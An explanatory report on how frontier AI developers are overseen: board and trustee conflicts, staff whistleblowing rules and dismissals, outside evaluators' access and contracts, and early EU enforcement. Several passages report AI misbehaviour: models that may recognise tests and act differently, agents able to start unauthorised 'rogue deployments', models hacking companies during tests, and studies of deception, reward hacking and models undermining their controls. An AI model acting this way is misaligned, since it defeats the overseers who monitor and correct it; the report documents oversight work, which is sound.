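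Some overseers have a financial reason to approve a release. According to Lichtenberg, each Anthropic co-founder owns about 240 million shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund, which implies that each co-founder owns about 1.4%. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that stake is worth roughly $21 billion, or about $4 billion after the 80% that each has pledged to give away. The trustees hold no equity, according to Anthropic (2026). OpenAI's Foundation owns 26% of the business it oversees, so delaying a release could reduce the money it has for charity. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

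The people being overseen may also have chosen their overseers. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees now elect their own successors. This keeps management from replacing a difficult trustee, but the board's first choices may have a lasting influence, because people tend to elect successors whose judgement resembles their own. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

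The cost of stopping may be the largest obstacle. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test of a public benefit corporation comes when the public benefit is expensive. Sharma suggests that, before approving a launch, a company should calculate the effect of a 90-day delay, including continuing computing bills and broken promises to customers. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, the directors cannot afford to use their veto. Sharma would also require anyone who overrides a pause to record the reasons before the release.

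### Whether an unused veto deters

A veto that nobody uses may still work if product teams strengthen weak safeguards to avoid a refusal. In 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether his committee had ever halted a release, so outsiders could not know whether it was deterring OpenAI or merely agreeing with it.

Someone with access to a developer's records could check whether the committee deters product teams before it makes a formal decision. If it does, there should be cases where a team moved a launch date because it expected questions, or ran an extra test because the committee had asked for one last time. The committee should also have sent back some cases with conditions. If it has approved every model on the planned date without asking for anything, product teams have little reason to fear it.

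Comparisons would be more persuasive than these traces alone. An investigator could compare the safeguards and delays in early release plans from before and after OpenAI's committee gained its firmer powers in October 2025, and do the same for Anthropic's Trust, which gained its review powers in April 2026. Faster models and new laws would complicate the result. The investigator could also compare releases that need approval with similar ones that fall just outside the rules. If the reviewed models get better safeguards before anyone reviews them, the veto is probably deterring carelessness. If teams instead keep relabelling large releases as minor updates, they take the veto seriously enough to avoid it.

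## How staff can object, and what happens to them

Employees can see whether a developer keeps its safety promises, while boards and outsiders rely mostly on what the company reports. If managers skip a required test, the person who was due to run it knows that day. It took a former OpenAI employee to reveal Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a similar argument in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. They wrote that without effective government oversight, staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. They added that ordinary whistleblower law did not help much, because it protects reports of illegal acts and many of the dangers they worried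 about involved nothing illegal.

An employee with a concern can raise it through an internal channel or with a director, a regulator, an outside evaluator or a journalist, or can resign. People further from the company are more independent of it, but they usually know less about the facts, and talking to them is riskier for the employee.

### Reporting inside the company

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously or by name, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. The choice matters because the officer also approves releases, so a complaint about a release may concern the officer's own decision. If a report is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

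Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, document its findings, correct any confirmed breach and protect whoever made the report from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update that includes unsubstantiated reports, so directors can notice if management keeps dismissing the same complaint. The company must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but it says only that it "may" tell the public.

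Employees can also report only what they are able to notice. Anthropic used to share its full, unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Since July 2026 it has promised the full reports to at least 200 employees and given the rest a minimally redacted version. The change is reasonable because Anthropic had grown and some of the material was highly sensitive, but fewer people can now spot a false statement in the redacted passages.

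Going directly to the board can be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, sent directors a memo criticising the company's security before he was dismissed in April 2024. By his account, which Mowshowitz discussed in *OpenAI #8*, the company warned him over the memo and later dismissed him for sharing a planning document with outside researchers. He said he believed he had removed anything sensitive from the document. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure.

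### Going to a regulator

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Its main whistleblower section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk".

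The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. An engineer who finds that a model makes attacks by human hackers far more destructive has therefore not found a catastrophic risk under this law, however large the attacks. But if the developer has also broken its published framework by ignoring the problem, any employee can report that. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this wider right to report violations as the law's major success, because staff can now tell the authorities when their employer misstates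 its safety practices.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports each quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, recover legal fees and ask for a quick court order. If the employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. This helps the employee considerably, because the company usually holds the evidence about its own motives.

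Legislators removed contractors from the protection, according to a California State Assembly analysis, although developers often hire contractors to attack and test their models. Outside evaluators are not protected either. The state can fine a developer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large", so a lawsuit is the more serious threat. The Institute for Law & AI points out that good faith is enough to use the anonymous channel, but an employee needs "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel correctly, be identified and have no claim under the section.

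European Union law covers more people. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the Act, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. It also covers relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. If they suffer for reporting it, the employer has to justify its action, and national law must provide compensation. The directive also protects some disclosures to the public, for instance after the authorities have failed to act in time. However, it works through the employment laws of member states. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a tip, but will probably have to rely on California law for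 protection if the employer finds out.

### Evaluators, journalists and exit agreements

An outside evaluator can understand a technical concern better than most regulators and may already have access to the model. But SB 53's main whistleblower section does not list evaluators or journalists among those a covered employee may report to. Whether staff can safely talk to either group depends mostly on their contracts and the company's information rules.

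For years, OpenAI's contracts discouraged even former staff from speaking out. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, expecting to lose about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman said he had not known about the equity provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that allowed OpenAI to do so.

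Within days of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms unless they were mutual. Even if OpenAI never used its power over equity, the threat could have kept people quiet, and because of the secrecy nobody could count how many.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that the company had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. Its policy now bars such terms where they could discourage someone from raising safety concerns in public, and lets people disclose that they have agreed to them. Both companies kept ordinary confidentiality terms, which protect trade secrets but can also cover the evidence for a complaint.

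Speaking to the press gets attention, but may not help the speaker's colleagues. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter in which executives hire a team of idealistic people to prevent harm, then lose interest and cut its funding. Some of the staff then speak out, and the company reorganises the team.

### Timnit Gebru and Google

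In 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with several colleagues about large language models, which Google was building. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* discussed the energy the models used, the biases they absorbed from their training data and the risk that people would mistake fluent text for understanding. Managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that she would agree a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. She also emailed an internal group, criticising the company's treatment of women and minority staff.

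Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, citing the tone of that email. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant research and that the authors had submitted it a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. Members of her team answered that Google often approved papers at shorter notice.

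The disagreement over whether Gebru resigned is partly about how to read her conditions. She had offered to negotiate a departure, and Google chose the date without negotiating. It is harder to tell whether Google objected to the paper's quality or to its conclusions. Records of how reviewers treated other late papers, including ones favourable to Google's products, would help settle this. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the distrust the episode had caused. The paper came out in March 2021. By then Google had also fired Gebru's co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

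### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI also gave the handling of information as its reason for dismissing three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

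OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose what the violations were.

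The three researchers gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models, and the researchers' joint letter says Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

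In the letter, published on October 8, they also denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of the Astra model to the technology news site The Information. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access, and said colleagues had become afraid to speak.

A company can have good reason to dismiss a critic who mishandles secrets, and it may have legal reasons not to publish the details. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports that Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, accepted that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But he argued that the type of information was crucial to whether a step as drastic as dismissal was justified. OpenAI's public wording could describe either reading an executive's email or telling METR too much, which would be quite different offences.

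The investigation's findings could show which rules the three broke and whether OpenAI had punished other staff for similar conduct. Without them, the public evidence does not establish either side's account of the motive. Even if OpenAI is right, the uncertainty harms employees who work with evaluators, because they cannot tell which conversations might end their careers. If Korbak's offence was what he told METR, SB 53 might not help him, because METR falls outside its list of protected recipients.

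### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3, two days after the Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals. He was not complaining about retaliation. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says he spent three and a half years at the company and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches. He also led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, according to 凤凰网.

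Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule. The company had "thrived by trial and error", he wrote, but its failures were becoming more dangerous as models improved. He said his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but launches came too quickly for them to take the necessary care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) also reports OpenAI's response that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

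Robinson helped write OpenAI's safety rules, so his view that rules were not enough deserves some weight. An internal reporting channel would probably not have helped him, because he was objecting to the pace of the whole company, and a company can move too fast without breaking its own rules.

### What departures prove

Jan Leike's statement that OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled to get computing power is direct evidence about the team's resources. Because people left for different reasons, the number of departures is much weaker evidence for a common inference from the team's loss, set out in an article in Lawfare, that the company had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. Fortune listed John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, among the departures in its account of the shrinking safety staff, but Schulman said when he left for Anthropic that he was not leaving because OpenAI failed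 to support alignment research. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week in February 2026. One of them, Zoë Hitzig, objected to advertising in ChatGPT, while Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic wrote of "interconnected crises" beyond AI and planned to study poetry.

The people who leave are also unlikely to be typical. Suppose two companies each have 100 safety staff. At one, 10 people think the company is reckless, and half of them resign. At the other, 50 think so, but only a tenth of them feel able to resign. Both companies lose five people, although the second has five times as many worried staff. Worried staff may stay because of money, immigration status, loyalty to colleagues or the hope of doing more good from inside, so staying does not show that someone approves.

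After Robinson's essay, some commenters online demanded that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience disclose how much equity they hold. Disclosure would be useful, but it would not show whether their concerns are right. Kokotajlo was prepared to give up a fortune, while someone who has already made one can speak more freely.

Records of what happens to complaints would be better evidence than records of departures. A developer could publish how many reports it received, how many it substantiated, how long it took to handle them and what it changed in response. It could also publish what share of the people who reported by name were still employed a year later, and the share for similar colleagues. Anthropic's policy and SB 53 already require regular updates to directors, so large developers should have much of this information. Publishing totals would not expose anyone if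 the company grouped small numbers together.

A low number of reports would still be ambiguous, since staff may have nothing to report or may not trust the channel. Asking staff in anonymous surveys whether they had seen a breach and whether they had reported it could help to separate the two explanations. If many saw breaches and few reported them, the channel is failing. Rewarding companies for low numbers would make this worse, because managers could lower the number by discouraging staff from reporting.

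After an incident like the Hugging Face attack, investigators could also search the company's records to find out whether anyone had warned about the weakness, who received the warning, and what they did about it.

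## What outside evaluators can see and say

Outside evaluators are organisations that test a developer's models or check its claims about risk. Their staff can criticise the developer without losing their jobs, but they mostly see what the developer agrees to show them, under a contract that limits what they can publish. Their independence depends mainly on these terms of the contract: who picks and pays them, what they can look at and when, whether the developer can cut or delay their report, and whether they can tell anyone if it obstructs them.

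The terms that outside testers work under can be very restrictive. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers, who needed written approval before publishing. Results from unreleased models counted as confidential, and one extract made the contract's terms confidential too. If OpenAI had blocked a report, the tester might have been unable to reveal either the findings or the rule used to block it. OpenAI said it checked reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and it approved several, including one by METR on GPT-5.

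Outsiders also often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. A model can do serious damage inside the company long before release. The risk depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Apollo studies deceptive behaviour in AI models and wants to work inside developers, so it would benefit if developers accepted this argument. But it can cite the Hugging Face attack, which arose too early in development for a test of the final model to catch.

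Apollo would prefer to use embedded assessors instead, meaning outside evaluators who have sustained working access inside a developer. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give such evaluators "employee-like" access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic began giving this access to a METR team in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has separate rules for outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

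### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Anthropic's policy has fairly strict rules for choosing a reviewer. The company must consult its board and get the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither can the people doing the review or their superiors. Those people also can't have relatives, romantic partners or housemates at the company. Under the policy, reviewers also should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success.

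These rules don't cover friendships or shared offices, which matter in a field this small. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the legal standard for an accountant's independence.

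OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to screen outsiders before letting them into its offices, but it could also use this power to keep out a harsh critic. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Refusing a fee removes one reason to please OpenAI, but Transluce still has an incentive to stay on good terms with the company because it plans a larger assessment there in early 2027.

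Anthropic also has considerable control over whether a risk report is reviewed. Its policy requires a review only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that the omissions are that serious. Anthropic declared the research threshold met in November 2026, so the requirement should apply to later reports if they are heavily redacted. The Trust can also request a review in other cases, but that review may be private.

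### Access and timing

Anthropic gave the six METR staff company hardware and workspace. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). This access makes it much harder for the company to show them only favourable evidence, because they can look for other evidence themselves. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators: SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, and the consulting firm Accenture.

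OpenAI's pilots are narrower. Transluce gets six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. They can also read selected tests, safety documents and many transcripts of earlier training and test runs. OpenAI decides whether to grant any requests for more. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access.

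Apollo Research has more time, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the team's plan to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will look for this in training, in tests and in OpenAI's internal use of its models, but within an agreed scope.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, though he welcomed the work and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners. OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting a different commitment, which companies made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz found this plausible but worried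 that OpenAI was retreating from Altman's stronger promise.

Reviews under Anthropic's policy give outsiders detailed information but start late. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk report before it goes to the board and the Trust, and the reviewer gets it within a week of that. Anthropic then asks for public comments within 30 days. A reviewer who finds a serious mistake can embarrass the company but may be too late to influence the decision the report justifies, although Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report. An embedded assessor can raise the same problem while staff are still running the tests.

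### Redactions, delays and refusals

The reviewer of an Anthropic risk report sees everything except what the company has to withhold for legal reasons. The reviewer must keep confidential information secret, but can publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. Anthropic also asks the reviewer to judge whether the public version leaves out too much.

Anthropic's August 2026 report illustrates why it is useful for an outside evaluator to read the full text. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up in its research below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR, which had read the private version, suggested that "roughly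 two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with the estimate, but it hid how close Anthropic might be to its own threshold.

METR's embedded team has similar freedom. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions. However, Anthropic can require the team to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

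Transluce controls the text of its report on OpenAI, with two large exceptions. OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information", a phrase that could cover most of what an embedded assessor learns. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious restriction because examining such models is one of the main reasons to embed an assessor. The full findings still go to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, so the restriction limits what the public learns more than what OpenAI's overseers learn.

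OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among the principles the company proposed in September, and the November agreements provide for disclosure periods. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a company's safety tests are weak, since customers and regulators may need to know this before the next release.

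The clearest improvement in the OpenAI pilots over the company's 2025 contracts is in what assessors can say about obstruction. Transluce can publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It can take a dispute through OpenAI's executives to the Safety and Security Committee, or go to the committee directly if that route fails. Apollo Research negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency".

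Apollo soon said publicly that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The December 4 article also reported that Apollo might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models could act against users. Readers of Apollo's final report will therefore know that the limited access may explain a failure to find a problem.

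### METR's review of a survey at Anthropic

In May 2026, METR, an outside evaluator, used private evidence to review one section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so those tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who were asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

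Anthropic gave a small METR team the survey questions, details of its follow-up conversations with employees, an internal review of the report, and some results from its monitoring of the pace of research. METR also used material from an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. The two organisations discussed the material in a shared Slack channel.

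The lowest probability that employees could choose in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box, so even if every employee chose it, the survey could not establish that the risk was very low. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher danger level in or out, and a heading above the main question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might encourage reassuring answers.

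Five employees initially gave answers implying a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but did not contact employees whose answers implied a low risk. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though METR had only summaries of the conversations. It also doubted that employees could judge such a question accurately, because software developers in its own experiments had misjudged how much AI affected their work.

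METR's broader objection to the argument was that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers entirely. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress could still accelerate dangerously. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was likely but wanted Anthropic to argue for it.

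METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. METR said the reviewers would probably have disagreed if they had relied on the company's evidence alone.

METR expected Anthropic to make two small corrections. The first was to its statement that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, because one of them had never directly answered the question. The second was to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. Alongside its original review, METR published an updated version without those two criticisms. It kept its objections to the survey's design and to the overall argument, and recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and more precise answers for future surveys.

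Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it did not remove anything. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no veto, and the October agreement on embedded staff had those terms.

### An assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, along with private information about how it used and monitored AI and how quickly its research was progressing.

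METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public facts it could disclose. It then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions after their comments. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to stop. It expected this to change within months.

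METR can repeat the procedure periodically, whether or not a company is about to release anything, which is an advantage over a review of one model. But METR let any company withdraw silently until the company approved the use of its private information, so a company that disliked its private report could have left. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company did so, and a silent departure would probably make the industry look safer than it is.

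METR disclosed other compromises. It mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. To protect its relationships with them, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and these choices may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part. But those choices make the report better evidence about the industry as a whole than about which company is the most careless.

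### The comparison with bank examiners

In 2026, outside testers with this kind of access, including METR (2026), found gaps in how companies monitored their own AI agents, and their findings led to changes.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. The daily work is similar, since both sit among the staff and can find problems that a company has not written up. But bank regulators have much more authority. In the United States, they can demand records, impose fines and order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and the bank can't end the supervision just because it dislikes the findings. METR works under a contract, and Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it and that METR has too few staff for the job.

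Evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners, whose findings about a particular bank usually stay confidential. METR can publish its findings, so a developer that ignores them may have to answer to customers, employees and legislators. Ending METR's access would also look bad after Amodei's public promise, which gives the company a reason to continue it. That reason is weakest when a report would do more damage than the publicity from ending access. Unless a law requires the review, the evaluator has to consider the risk of losing access before each confrontation.

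Bank examiners can also check a bank against established rules, such as how much capital it must hold. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" AI safety, because nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to pass such tests. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that other researchers can argue about it and develop standards.

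Anthropic replies to this kind of demand that publishing some evidence would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, so it shows that evidence to evaluators instead. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a biological test or a security system, but a poor one for withholding the questions in a staff survey. Those questions would be of little use to an attacker, and any competent survey researcher who saw them could have made the same criticisms as METR.

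## How national laws reach into a developer

A regulator can demand documents from a developer and fine it for refusing, whereas METR and Apollo Research can examine a developer only on terms it has accepted. By December 2026 the European Union had begun to use these regulatory powers on developers of general-purpose AI models. California had a narrower law in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect on January 1, 2027. China was checking AI services before the public could use them.

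A law can require a developer to test its models, document the results, publish them, report incidents, appoint someone responsible, allow an audit or get approval before a release. European and American laws impose most of these requirements, but not the need for approval.

| Duty | EU, for developers that sign its Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Test for severe risks | Yes, before release and throughout a model's life | As the developer's own framework provides |
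| Give documents to officials | Full framework and a report on each model | Summaries of risks from internal use (California and New York) |
| Publish | Summaries, where needed to manage risk | Safety framework and a report on each new model |
| Report incidents | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
| Appoint someone responsible | Yes, among executives and at board level | No, but the framework must describe internal governance |
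| Admit an auditor | Outside evaluators for most new models | Only in Illinois, from 2028 |
| Seek approval before release | No | No |

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. All providers must document their models and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

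The Act states these duties briefly, and the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* fills in the detail. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory to write a safety framework and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting it. Before releasing a model, the company has to assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Anthropic removed references to cyber operations from its scaling policy in February 2026, but as a signatory it still has to assess the risk of large cyberattacks for the EU.

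The company then writes a Model Report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can look at some of the evidence directly. The company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires. It does not have to wait for officials to read the report before releasing the model. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version.

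The Code also covers who does this work inside the company. A signatory can meet the rule by following a pattern close to the three lines of defence that banks use. A board committee oversees risk, the executives who run research and products manage it, another executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors them, and an auditor checks the whole arrangement. Anthropic's choice of its chief science officer as Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI's decision to put research and safety under the same vice president would probably not fit this pattern. Both companies could comply by giving the monitoring job to another executive, or by showing that a different arrangement is suitable.

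The developer still sets its own risk tiers and its own criteria for what is acceptable. But the Code requires the framework to be "state-of-the-art", and officials who see the full text can challenge a weak one.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU’s AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta is still bound by the Act and has to show in some other way that it complies.

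### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use these powers if the talks are not enough, according to its own *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

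The office soon had a difficult case. In July OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. Reuters reported on July 31 that both developers had told the Commission before telling the public.

On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Companies with the most advanced models had to answer extra questions about systemic risk. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose model providers in the EU, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On September 11 a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. Cornelißen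 (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with particular incidents.

In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies but said the AI Office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

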